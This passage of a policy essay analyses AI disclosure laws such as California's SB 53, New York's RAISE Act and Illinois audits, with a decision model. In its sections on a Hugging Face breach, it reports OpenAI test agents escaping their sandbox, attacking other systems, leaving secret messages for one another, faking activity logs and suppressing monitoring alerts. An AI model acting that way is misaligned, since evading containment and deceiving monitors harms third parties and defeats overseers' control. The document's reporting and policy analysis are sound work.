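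Each state that copies a disclosure law makes it harder for the next state to pass a different one. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that the New York and Michigan bills covered different companies and models from SB 53, and it wanted states to align their definitions. Companies benefit from having one set of rules, but if ten states share a disclosure law, a legislator who wants a stricter one in the eleventh has to justify both the stricter rule and the inconsistency.

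Illinois departed from the pattern anyway. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, suggests that the state's audits may begin a phase of regulation focused on verification as well as disclosure. So copying doesn't have to keep the rule at its weakest version.

Disclosure could last if Congress enacted a disclosure rule and barred states from going further, because states could then no longer strengthen it. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers SB 53 a good first step for a state but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework, largely for this reason. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can return to a subject, whereas changing a federal law can take years even when people generally agree that it should change. The group wants any federal law to include verification and minimum standards, and to let an agency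 change which developers the law covers and act quickly in an emergency.

### Whether a weak law is easier to strengthen than no law

Supporters of SB 53 can answer that all four of these worries depend on the law staying as legislators wrote it. Once a law exists, a legislator who wants more can add a single duty without changing its definitions, reporting office or penalties. Opponents of SB 1047 could attack every part of it at once, and the governor's main objection was to its size threshold. He has since signed a law with the same computing threshold, so he would find it harder to raise that objection against an amendment.

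Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology also recommends changes to the law's main definitions each year. Without updates, the law would miss more and more of the models it is meant to cover. According to Reason Foundation's article, algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. After four years at that rate, a developer could match a model that needs 10^26 operations today using about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold. But the annual review concerns which models and companies the law covers, so it gives legislators no regular occasion to consider whether developers should have to prove their models are safe.

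Amending a disclosure law is less of an advantage than it seems, because a safety mandate needs the same votes and signature whether it is passed as an amendment or a new act. The companies that opposed SB 1047 would recognise the mandate in either form, and opponents can also use amendments to weaken a law. Illinois is the best evidence that amending is easier. Its legislators adopted nearly the same definitions and duties as California's and added audits, but they did so in a new act in another state. Until a state makes its own disclosure law stricter, that claim remains mostly an inference.

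### The case for stopping at disclosure

Few people argue that governments should never go beyond disclosure. The usual position is that disclosure is the right rule for now, with no end date specified.

In an article on SB 53, for example, Reason Foundation praises the law for requiring disclosure and incident reports instead of "rigid technical requirements or pre-deployment approvals", and for leaving developers room to experiment. It expects the reports to help lawmakers refine the rules later. It also warns that the quarterly risk summaries could become a formality that buries real information, and that legislators may then reach for "heavier tools". In this view, a mandate follows if disclosure fails, rather than if it works, as in the transition view.

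Ball makes the most developed argument that disclosure is the right result. In *Be It Enacted*, an article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that prescriptive rules on frontier risks are "likely to cause more problems than they solve", and proposed a federal law that would make developers assess and limit those risks themselves and tell the public how. His draft of that law, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), calls tort law "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to fast-changing AI. Tort law is the body of law, mostly made by judges, under which injured people sue for compensation. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

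His bill would require more disclosure than SB 53 in some respects. Developers would have to publish the criteria under which they would stop training or releasing a model. Critical safety incidents would include the first time a model reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds, an item California's legislators dropped. The bill covers any developer that has spent $1 billion on AI research in the past 36 months, whatever its revenue. Ball gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily and intends to sell nothing until it has built a system far beyond human ability. SB 53's main duties would not apply to such a company until it had $500 million in revenue.

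In return, states could not impose new disclosure duties on developers for three years, nor new rules in a few other areas such as pricing and mental health. The federal disclosure duties would have no end date. Critics of SB 53 fear a similar arrangement, although this bar on state action would expire.

#### Whether anyone can write a good test

The scientific argument is that nobody yet knows enough to write a pass-or-fail safety test. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) said that agreed standards and comprehensive evaluation methods could take months to years to develop, and that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months.

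In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei draws on his company's experience with its voluntary safety policy. He writes that when a company commits itself to a fixed list of requirements for future models, items that turn out to matter little can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. He gives no data for the 95 percent figure, so it seems to be an impression. He adds that a company can revise its own policy but that changing legislation is much harder.

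Ball also worries about getting stuck in a bad arrangement. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this was his big concern and that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices limit later ones. His worry is close to the entrenchment argument, applied to strict rules. A poor test written into law would also gain defenders, including the firms that administer it and the companies that know how to pass it.

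#### Delay, and who can afford approval

Approval takes time. Amodei says a drug candidate typically spends 7 to 8 years in the American or European regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work or aren't safe. Nobody proposes anything so slow for AI, but even a six-month wait would be long in a field where evaluation methods go out of date within months, and people would go without the model's benefits in the meantime.

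Approval also has a fixed cost, which takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If approval cost $10 million per model, that would be 2 percent of yearly revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.05 percent for one that earns $20 billion. A legislature can reduce this burden by exempting smaller companies, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier rules should apply to large developers as a whole rather than to particular models or uses. But an exemption protects newcomers only until they grow, and a small company could also train a dangerous model.

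A government that can approve models can also use that power to favour or punish developers. Rinehart describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department put export restrictions on Mythos and on Fable 5, a publicly available model derived from it, which restricted all access to both. The department lifted them on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks and to work with the government on future releases. He calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime", in which companies depend on standards that officials set in secret. The episode is a reason to distrust an approval power. But disclosure laws don't prevent the federal government from blocking a model, and a written mandate with published criteria and a right of appeal would leave officials less discretion than they used in June.

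Ball himself has moved slightly beyond disclosure. In *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, a podcast episode from May, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed Ball and Frazier's proposal for a voluntary scheme in which the government would "kick the tires" of frontier models with help from CAISI, its AI testing centre. They also discussed whether licensing in the style of the Food and Drug Administration is eventually inevitable.

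#### How disclosure is supposed to work without a mandate

The end-state view depends on someone using the disclosed information. Customers and investors can leave a developer whose reports look careless. Journalists can compare what companies promised with what they did. An insurer can read a developer's framework before deciding what to charge for cover. If someone is hurt, the framework can become evidence in a lawsuit. If Corvane, the invented company from the earlier example, had released its model and contributed to a disaster, the victims' lawyers could have told a jury that it had promised to "substantially reduce" the danger and then released the model with safeguards that had failed in 2 of 50 tests.

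SB 53 gives injured people no right to sue under the act, so they would have to bring an ordinary tort claim and show that the model contributed to the harm. That could be hard if an attacker used several tools. The Stanford essayist recognises that the theory behind disclosure rules has a long history in fields such as securities regulation, and that it made rules possible where stricter ones would have failed politically, but doubts that it suits a technology with catastrophic risks. Studies of disclosure rules in other fields are a better test of the general theory than argument is.

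### How Anthropic's position moved

In its 2025 proposal, Anthropic relied on much the same scientific argument as supporters of the end-state view, but it called disclosure an interim step that could show whether further regulation was warranted. By June 2026 the company had decided that it was. In a framework for governments, Anthropic (2026) wrote that transparency alone is not enough and proposed rules for developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

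These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the automation of research that could worsen the other three. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to start using an independent evaluator. The evaluator would have access to their best models and unredacted reports and would publish a review. An agency could fine a developer, or forbid it to release further models until it corrected a violation. Violations would include skipping an evaluation, choosing an unqualified evaluator, and running models that the assessments found to pose a significant catastrophic risk. To limit abuse, the law might require the agency to act through the courts and only on the listed grounds.

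Anthropic's proposal stops short of a full safety mandate because developers would not need approval before each release, but it does move part of the burden of proof onto them. Under SB 53, missing evidence about a model's safety usually works in the developer's favour, whereas under the proposal it could be grounds for blocking the developer's next model. In his essay, Amodei compares frontier models with aircraft and says the government should block or reverse the release of models that don't meet high safety standards.

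The move supports the transition view's claim that evidence changes minds, but it does not show that disclosure laws supplied the evidence. Amodei writes that the plan in 2025 was to gather evidence through transparency and then use it to write targeted laws, and that the risks have now become clear. But the evidence he names is the abilities Anthropic found in its own product, Mythos, and he does not mention any report filed under SB 53. Anthropic's commercial interests may also have influenced the move, since a large company with a safety team can meet testing rules more easily than most of its competitors.

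The scientific obstacle also remained. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 framework that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't yet exist, but the company now considered the danger greater, and so saw more risk in waiting for better tests. Someone who thinks the danger is still small could agree with Anthropic about the science and prefer disclosure.

### Harms that nobody can correct afterwards

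Disclosure without a requirement to show safety relies heavily on lawsuits or lost customers to make a developer do better after people find out about a mistake. That works when the first mistake is survivable, but Anthropic chose its four dangers because the harm could be severe and difficult to reverse. Amodei also notes that in biology attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.

Ball accepts part of this. On 80,000 Hours he mocked the idea that holding a terrorist liable for a pandemic is enough ("I look forward to suing them"), and said AI companies have a responsibility to reduce well-known dangers of misuse.

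Even when the AI company is the defendant, liability deters less as harms get larger. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to 100,000 deaths and a court would award $5 million for each. The damages would be $500 billion, so the expected harm is $50 million, and safeguards that removed the risk would be worth up to that much. But a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $5 million, and its owners have no financial reason to spend more than $5 million on safeguards. Insurance doesn't solve this unless an insurer will cover the full $500 billion, or the law makes companies buy that much cover.

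This is a good argument against relying on disclosure and lawsuits for the worst harms, but a weaker one for a mandate, because a mandate prevents an irreversible harm only if the test can detect the danger. If it can't, official approval gives false reassurance. The argument is strongest for dangers that are both irreversible and testable, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a pathogen.

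### A small model of the choice

The three views disagree partly about a few quantities, as a simple model can show. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose reformers in a state with no law can either accept a disclosure law or hold out for a safety mandate. A mandate is worth 1, disclosure alone is worth *v*, and no law is worth 0. The chance of a later mandate is *d* if they accept the disclosure law and *h* if they hold out.

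If they accept, they get a mandate with probability *d* and otherwise keep disclosure, so the expected value is *d* + (1 − *d*)*v*. If they hold out, they get a mandate with probability *h* and otherwise nothing, so the expected value is *h*. Accepting is better when *d* + (1 − *d*)*v* > *h*, or equivalently *d* > (*h* − *v*) / (1 − *v*). The table gives this threshold.

| Chance of a mandate if reformers hold out (*h*) | Disclosure worth 0.2 | Disclosure worth 0.05 |
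|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Accept whatever *d* is | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

In this model, the transition view is that *d* is greater than *h*, and the entrenchment view is that it is smaller. Even if the entrenchment view is right, whether reformers should hold out also depends on how much good disclosure does by itself. If *h* is 0.3 and *v* is 0.2, a disclosure law that halved the chance of a mandate to 0.15 would still be worth accepting, because its expected value would be 0.32, compared with 0.3 for holding out. If *v* were only 0.05, the law's expected value would be 0.19 and reformers should hold out.

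On the end-state view, the mandate is worth no more than *v*. Someone who thinks a mandate would do less good than disclosure should accept the disclosure law whatever the value of *d*, and hope that *d* is small. Supporters of the transition and end-state views can therefore back the same bill and then disagree about the next one. Anthropic and Ball both favoured disclosure rules in 2025, but a year later Anthropic wanted a power to block releases while Ball was proposing voluntary tests.

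The model leaves out a great deal. It treats every mandate as equally good, but one that officials design with several years of evidence may be better than one that a legislature passes in a panic. It assumes that one group of reformers makes one choice, but California's reformers settled for disclosure after the governor vetoed the stricter bill they had sought. A disaster would raise both *d* and *h*, and a useful disclosure law might make a disaster less likely. A federal ceiling could push *d* close to zero after a state had already chosen.

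The largest omission from this calculation is time. Suppose a mandate loses 10 percent of its value for every year of delay, because developers release more powerful models in the meantime. If the disclosure route takes five years longer than holding out, the mandate it leads to is worth 0.59 instead of 1. With *h* at 0.3 and *v* at 0.2, *d* must then exceed about 0.26, twice the earlier figure. If holding out takes five years longer instead, its expected value falls from 0.3 to about 0.18. Disclosure alone is worth 0.2, so reformers should accept it even if that meant giving up any chance of a mandate.

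## What disclosure laws have produced since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so there are now eleven months of practice to compare with the transition view. If that view is right, outsiders should have begun to learn new things from company disclosures, and officials should have received further information through reports and become better at judging it. Disclosure also faced a hard test in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools.

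### What developers published

Most of the companies with the most capable models had published safety frameworks before SB 53. Since January, large developers have had to keep one in force, and Attorney General Rob Bonta can sue a company that violates its own framework. The act doesn't assign any office to collect or compare the frameworks. Each company posts its own in its own format, which leaves the comparison to nonprofits and academics.

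In 2025, legislators wrote into the findings of SB 53 that not all developers report in a way that is "consistent and sufficient". The sentence also appears on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page through which developers file reports, but it describes the problem legislators wanted to fix, not the law's first year. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still treated some basic matters as choices for California to make, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort the incident information they receive.

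The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large developers on how much they disclose, provides a baseline because it came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, but many of the questions changed between editions, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. Only an edition that scores what companies disclosed in 2026 could show an effect of SB 53. Even that would be an imprecise measure, because many of the questions cover matters outside the law, such as training data and energy use.

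KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the latest AI Safety Index found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds. The index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates nine leading AI companies twice a year. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so its ratings are not neutral, but anyone can check this finding by comparing the companies' old and new documents.

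A developer can put its more ambitious promises in a voluntary document and the ones that are easier to keep in the document that the state can enforce. Anthropic, for example, keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the framework it published to comply with SB 53. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer commit to pausing for lack of adequate safeguards if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Because the two documents are separate, the promise it dropped may never have been enforceable.

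The evidence doesn't establish that SB 53 caused companies to weaken their promises. A company that can be sued over a commitment has a reason to loosen it, but competition explains the Anthropic change at least as well, and it is the reason built into the new policy. The result is mixed for the transition view. Outsiders can see companies weakening their promises, which is useful evidence for a legislator who doubts that voluntary promises will hold, but nothing in the act slows this.

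### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release violated the law (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from going rogue, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release. Fortune reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that a model needs the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk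 occurs together with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone on long tasks.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework and lets it change that framework openly. It doesn't specify what happens when a company keeps the text unchanged but explains, on the day it releases a model, that the text requires less than a reader might think. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

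Fortune noted that penalties could have reached millions of dollars, depending on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Bonta's office told the magazine it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. Press reports of the suit Bonta later brought against OpenAI do not mention the complaint.

Disclosure partly worked in this case. A small nonprofit was able to compare OpenAI's framework with its safety report and find an apparent contradiction. This would once have been only an embarrassment, but the law made it a possible offence. OpenAI had published both kinds of document before it was required to, so the law added only the threat of a penalty. The accusation stalled at the point where an official would have to decide which reading of the framework was correct.

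### How outsiders learned about the Hugging Face breach

The people who designed SB 53 wanted officials to hear about dangers that the public couldn't see. The table shows how information about the Hugging Face breach actually moved, based on reports from KQED, Mission Local, the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) and CBS News (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

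| Date in 2026 | What outsiders learned | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An automated attacker had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own post |
| 21 July | The attacker was a set of OpenAI models under test | OpenAI's own post |
| 10 August | Cal OES did not regard the breach as reportable | A hearing in the California Assembly |
| Late August | About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack | Investigators whom OpenAI had invited in |
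| September | OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May | Reuters |
| Late September | OpenAI agents had interacted in unexpected ways with two US agencies' websites | OpenAI's review of its models' behaviour |
| 16 November | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | The Attorney General's lawsuit, citing what OpenAI had told his office |

None of these facts is known to have come from a report under SB 53. Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg in July that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. OpenAI was not required to tell Cal OES, however.

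Officials in other states relied on press reports. On 4 August a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the breach. Their letter, Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), cites an article from the technology site Tom's Hardware and a Reuters story whose sources said the company hadn't noticed the breach for a week.

The most detailed evidence came from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit groups that study risks from AI. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. "The researchers' report did a good job," said Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy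 group Encode AI, but he added that it barely touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. The researchers could therefore describe in some depth what the agents did, but what OpenAI knew, and when, remained unclear.

Companies also differed in what they disclosed voluntarily. In July, according to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed cases of models escaping containment. Meta disclosed incidents after the Hugging Face story broke. The other developers may have had better controls, not looked for incidents, or decided not to disclose them. SB 53 doesn't help outsiders tell which.

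### Whether SB 53 required a report

Cal OES decided that the breach did not have to be reported under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in its Homeland Security Division, told the Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

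The breach clearly did not fit three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. Loss of control and tampering with model weights count only if they cause death or injury, and the breach caused neither. It also fell far short of the third kind's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get round safety controls, is closer. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) correctly lists it, but KQED and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* both describe the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. According to Mission Local's account of the investigators' findings, the OpenAI agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which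 looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring.

The law covers deception only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it, and KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad to me. OpenAI designed its test to measure how good the models were at hacking, and such a test is not obviously designed to elicit false logs. A court could reasonably decide that the exclusion didn't apply.

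The other condition, that the deception show a materially increased catastrophic risk, is harder to meet. Hundreds of agents carried out a cyberattack that no human had directed, which is one of the kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. But the definition also requires the prospect of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and these agents were looking for the answers to a test. I would guess that most lawyers would advise a developer that no report was due. The developer is also the first to make that judgement. Members of the public can file reports through Cal OES's portal, but they rarely have the logs.

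Legislators should not have been surprised. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had reached the reporting thresholds when the law passed. Senator Wiener, who was then running for Congress partly on his record on AI, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He may be right, since that bill counted a model acting autonomously without a user's request among its reportable incidents and did not exclude tests. But it also required that the incident demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument.

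A wider definition would not have brought faster news of this breach. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report, and OpenAI announced the link on 21 July, so its deadline would have been 5 August at the latest.

Reporting the earlier incidents could have made a difference. Besides the German website in May, OpenAI's agents reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to the state's complaint as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If OpenAI had recognised these events at the time and had to report them, Cal OES could have learned that test agents were getting out, some weeks before they reached Hugging Face, though it may not have known what to do with the information. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California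 to strengthen its AI safety laws*, and the state is considering a wider list of reportable incidents.

### What the confidential reports may contain

SB 53 also requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of risk from internal use, which could have contained a warning. On the default three-month schedule, OpenAI would have owed about two summaries by the time of the breach. A summary that discussed agents getting out of test environments would have been the kind of non-public evidence that the transition view relies on.

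Nobody outside the company and the state can tell whether one did, because the law exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from public records requests (text of the act, Counsel Stack). Officials may pass incident reports on to the legislature and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) noted before the law took effect that these could still be redacted to remove what the companies call trade secrets.

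Bauer-Kahan's remarks suggest that little had reached legislators by August. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," she told the hearing. She chairs the committee that handles privacy and AI bills, so she should be among those who know if confidential disclosures are informing legislation. Cal OES may hold useful summaries that it hasn't shared. Those would help the state's emergency planners but do little to prepare a stricter law.

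### The Attorney General's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to press accounts, the complaint makes two claims, neither under SB 53. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, a consumer protection statute that bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI disputes the case, and no court has yet ruled on either claim.

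The accounts don't mention SB 53. The complaint could still cite it, because the word "unlawful" in the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. But reporters would probably have mentioned the disclosure law if it were central to the case.

Bonta had practical reasons to rely on laws other than SB 53. He couldn't accuse OpenAI of failing to file a report that Cal OES had said wasn't required. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and has a good-faith exemption. The act provides only for penalties, but Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them.

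Money seems to matter less to the case. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 reported losses of control as one violation, each of the two named OpenAI entities would owe $200,000. Courts can count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, which could make the sum far larger. One proven violation of SB 53 could cost up to $1 million, as much as 400 violations at $2,500 each.

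California's case appears to rely heavily on OpenAI's published statements. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Bonta also notes that OpenAI had spoken about the risk of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports his argument, quoted in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The Associated Press reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's own finding that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts.

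Supporters of the end-state view expect disclosure to work much like this, with published claims becoming evidence when something goes wrong. But this case did not depend on a disclosure law, since the accounts cite general public assurances and voluntary reports, not anything SB 53 required the company to publish.

The suit also exposes a problem with relying on voluntary disclosure. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that it seemed to pick on his company for a problem that all the big labs have found. Bonta says the cause is OpenAI's culture of putting growth ahead of safety, and he may be right. But OpenAI published the most about its failures and so gave the state the most material to sue with, which gives its competitors a reason to publish less. Requiring every developer to report the same events would remove the advantage of staying quiet.

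### Access, staff and money

The state's trouble in getting answers is relevant to whether agencies are becoming able to judge safety claims. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company.

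By November the state was complaining that OpenAI had provided "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites the trade publication CyberScoop. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other, might produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of it private.

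California's disclosure law, SB 53, doesn't seem to have helped the state act sooner on OpenAI. Alabama has no frontier AI law, but its Attorney General, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, about five weeks before California's (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the breach, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry. All of them are using general powers that predate SB 53.

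Bonta had one advantage that came from neither source, a binding agreement with OpenAI under which his office cleared the company's conversion into a for-profit in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which passes on a Politico report, quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He seems to have known more than other officials at an early stage, and he has no such agreement with OpenAI's competitors.

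Less is public about Cal OES, the agency that is supposed to receive the reports. It handles them through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose web page offers the frontier AI portal alongside a service that helps local governments share cyber threat information. The page does not give the staffing or budget for the AI work, or the number of reports received. The Governor of California (2026) said in August that the state was expanding the centre's role as its hub for cyber threat intelligence. That may help with incidents like the Hugging Face breach, but tracing an intrusion takes different skills from judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or whether a safety case is sound.

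Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie report while at the University of Oxford, has moved to Cal OES, which is one small sign that the state is hiring. The report lists five other contributors who have since changed jobs, two of whom went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Six people are too few to prove anything, but the state is hiring from the same small group as the companies it oversees.

When Governor Newsom sought advice on stricter rules in the autumn, much of it still came from outside the state government. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names four outside experts, three of them professors, who advised the Government Operations Agency on its November report. The agency also consulted Cal OES, giving it a more active role than storing reports. This is the best evidence so far that administering the law has given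 an agency input on the next one. Whether Cal OES contributed anything it had learned from developers' filings isn't public.

### New York's new office

New York is trying to build capacity differently, through a frontier AI office that its RAISE Act sets up inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and legislators passed agreed amendments in 2026. Large developers had to start registering with the state in November 2026, and their main duties begin on 1 January 2027.

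Three features could matter for the transition view. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, so officials should learn of reportable incidents sooner. The office can also charge developers fees, and an agency with its own income doesn't have to compete for money in every state budget and can hire technical staff who stay long enough to learn the work. Finally, a financial regulator is used to demanding documents from companies and arguing with their lawyers, which is a better background for judging safety claims than emergency management.

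The 72-hour limit applies only to listed incidents, and New York's definitions are nearly the same as California's. A breach like the one at Hugging Face might therefore fall outside the New York law as well. The office has no operating record yet. Through registration, the state learns which companies it will supervise, but not how safe they are.

### Reviews that have not fallen due

Both laws require officials to look back at how things are going, and in early December 2026 most of that work still lay ahead.

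| Review | Who produces it | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymised summary of critical safety incidents | Cal OES | 2027, then yearly |
| Anonymised summary of whistleblower reports | California Attorney General | 2027, then yearly |
| Advice on updating the definitions of covered models and developers | California Department of Technology | Due by 1 January 2027, then yearly |
| Yearly public report on frontier AI | New York's new office | After its duties begin in January 2027 |

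It would be unfair to fault California for summaries that aren't due yet. The Department of Technology's advice could also matter soon. Newsom's spokesperson Tara Gallegos defended the governor's record to Mission Local by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the department doesn't review the law's definition of an incident, and that definition excluded the Hugging Face breach.

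The first Cal OES summary will show how much the reporting system has collected. If it lists several deceptive-model incidents that the public had not heard of, the confidential route will look much better than it does now. If it lists none, readers won't be able to tell whether companies had nothing to report or chose not to report it. Cal OES has already decided that the Hugging Face breach, the most widely reported AI incident of the year, fell below the threshold, so the summary need not mention it.

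## What states did after passing disclosure laws

By early December 2026, Illinois had enacted yearly audits of the largest developers, and California had set up a system for recognising outside safety checkers. The governors of California and New York had raised the idea of shutting down dangerous models in an emergency. No state had enacted a safety mandate, though a report that Governor Newsom commissioned comes close to proposing one.

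### Audits that California dropped and Illinois adopted

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, a draft of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits starting in 2030. Auditors could have seen any materials they reasonably needed, and the Attorney General would have received the results.

Legislators dropped the audits in early September 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and moved companies' risk assessments of internal use out of the public documents. They removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers, so any such change now requires a new vote.

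AI audit requirements failed repeatedly in California, and by July 2026 the state had not enacted one. Bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care also lost their audit requirements as they moved through the legislature. The committee found a possible explanation in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups, which called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". The groups wanted auditors to have certification, duties of confidentiality and clear standards before anyone relied on their reports. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and against what standard.

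That may be too generous to the opponents. When Senator Jerry McNerney proposed SB 813 to supply such rules, the Chamber also opposed that bill unless he amended it, arguing that the seven members of his planned standards commission could not know enough about every field where people use AI.

Illinois required audits without waiting for an auditing profession to develop. Its legislature passed SB 315 in late May 2026, Governor Pritzker signed it in July, and yearly audits begin in 2028. The audit clause resembles the one California dropped. Auditors get all materials reasonably necessary for their work. They must report material departures from the law's requirements and the company's explanation for them, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose their own conflicts of interest. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the reports, and the public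 gets a high-level summary.

Unlike SB 53, this gives someone outside the company a legal right to see the records behind its published claims. It would still do little about Corvane, the invented company from the earlier example, because Corvane's promise was vague. An Illinois auditor would see that 2 of 50 attacks had succeeded and probably still find that the company had complied.

### Two California laws on who may check

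Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 lets the state recognise independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies with enough technical expertise to judge whether an AI system is safe.

Neither law requires developers to use these bodies, as CalMatters reported. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that audits are mandatory, but the article describes only a framework and a registry.

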